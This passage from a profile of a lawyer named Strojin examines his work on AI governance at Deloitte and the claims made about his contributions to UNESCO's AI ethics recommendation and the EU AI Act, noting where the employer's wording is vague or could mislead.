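According to Deloitte, the centre deals mainly with governance, compliance and literacy, and part of his job is to develop strategies for selling these services. In an undated brochure, Deloitte credits its team with setting up AI governance frameworks for one of the largest banks in Romania and one of the largest in Slovenia. Such frameworks usually set out who may approve an AI system, what checks it needs and who is responsible if it goes wrong. The team also advised Romania's digitalisation authority on legal requirements. The brochure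 lists Strojin on the team alongside two Romanian specialists but does not specify which work each of them did.

He is also a contact for Deloitte's *AI regulation in the financial sector*, an undated publication for banks and other financial firms. It covers uses of AI such as automated payment reconciliation and personalised financial advice, and risks such as bias and poor data. Deloitte does not identify him as the publication's author.

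The 2024 biography lists "AI alignment", compliance and governance among his activities. Researchers normally use "AI alignment" to mean making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but in a lawyer's biography it more likely means bringing a client's use of AI into line with the law. Strojin's biographies describe no technical research, and Deloitte's current profile lists "literacy" instead of "alignment".

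Two other claims about his work come from Strojin himself and his employer, Deloitte. According to his current Deloitte profile, he worked on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, a non-binding text that 193 states adopted. The 2024 biography doesn't mention this. Both mention that he was involved in developing the EU AI Act, "throughout the process" according to the Deloitte profile, but neither gives his title or describes what he did.

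The brochure also calls him an "AI Act contributor from his previous position in the Council of Europe". That wording could mislead a client, because the Council of Europe had no vote on the Act. It did exchange information with the EU, and the European Commission briefed the CAI on the Act's progress while Strojin was vice-chair. He could have contributed through those contacts or through the Slovenian government, but Deloitte does not say which.
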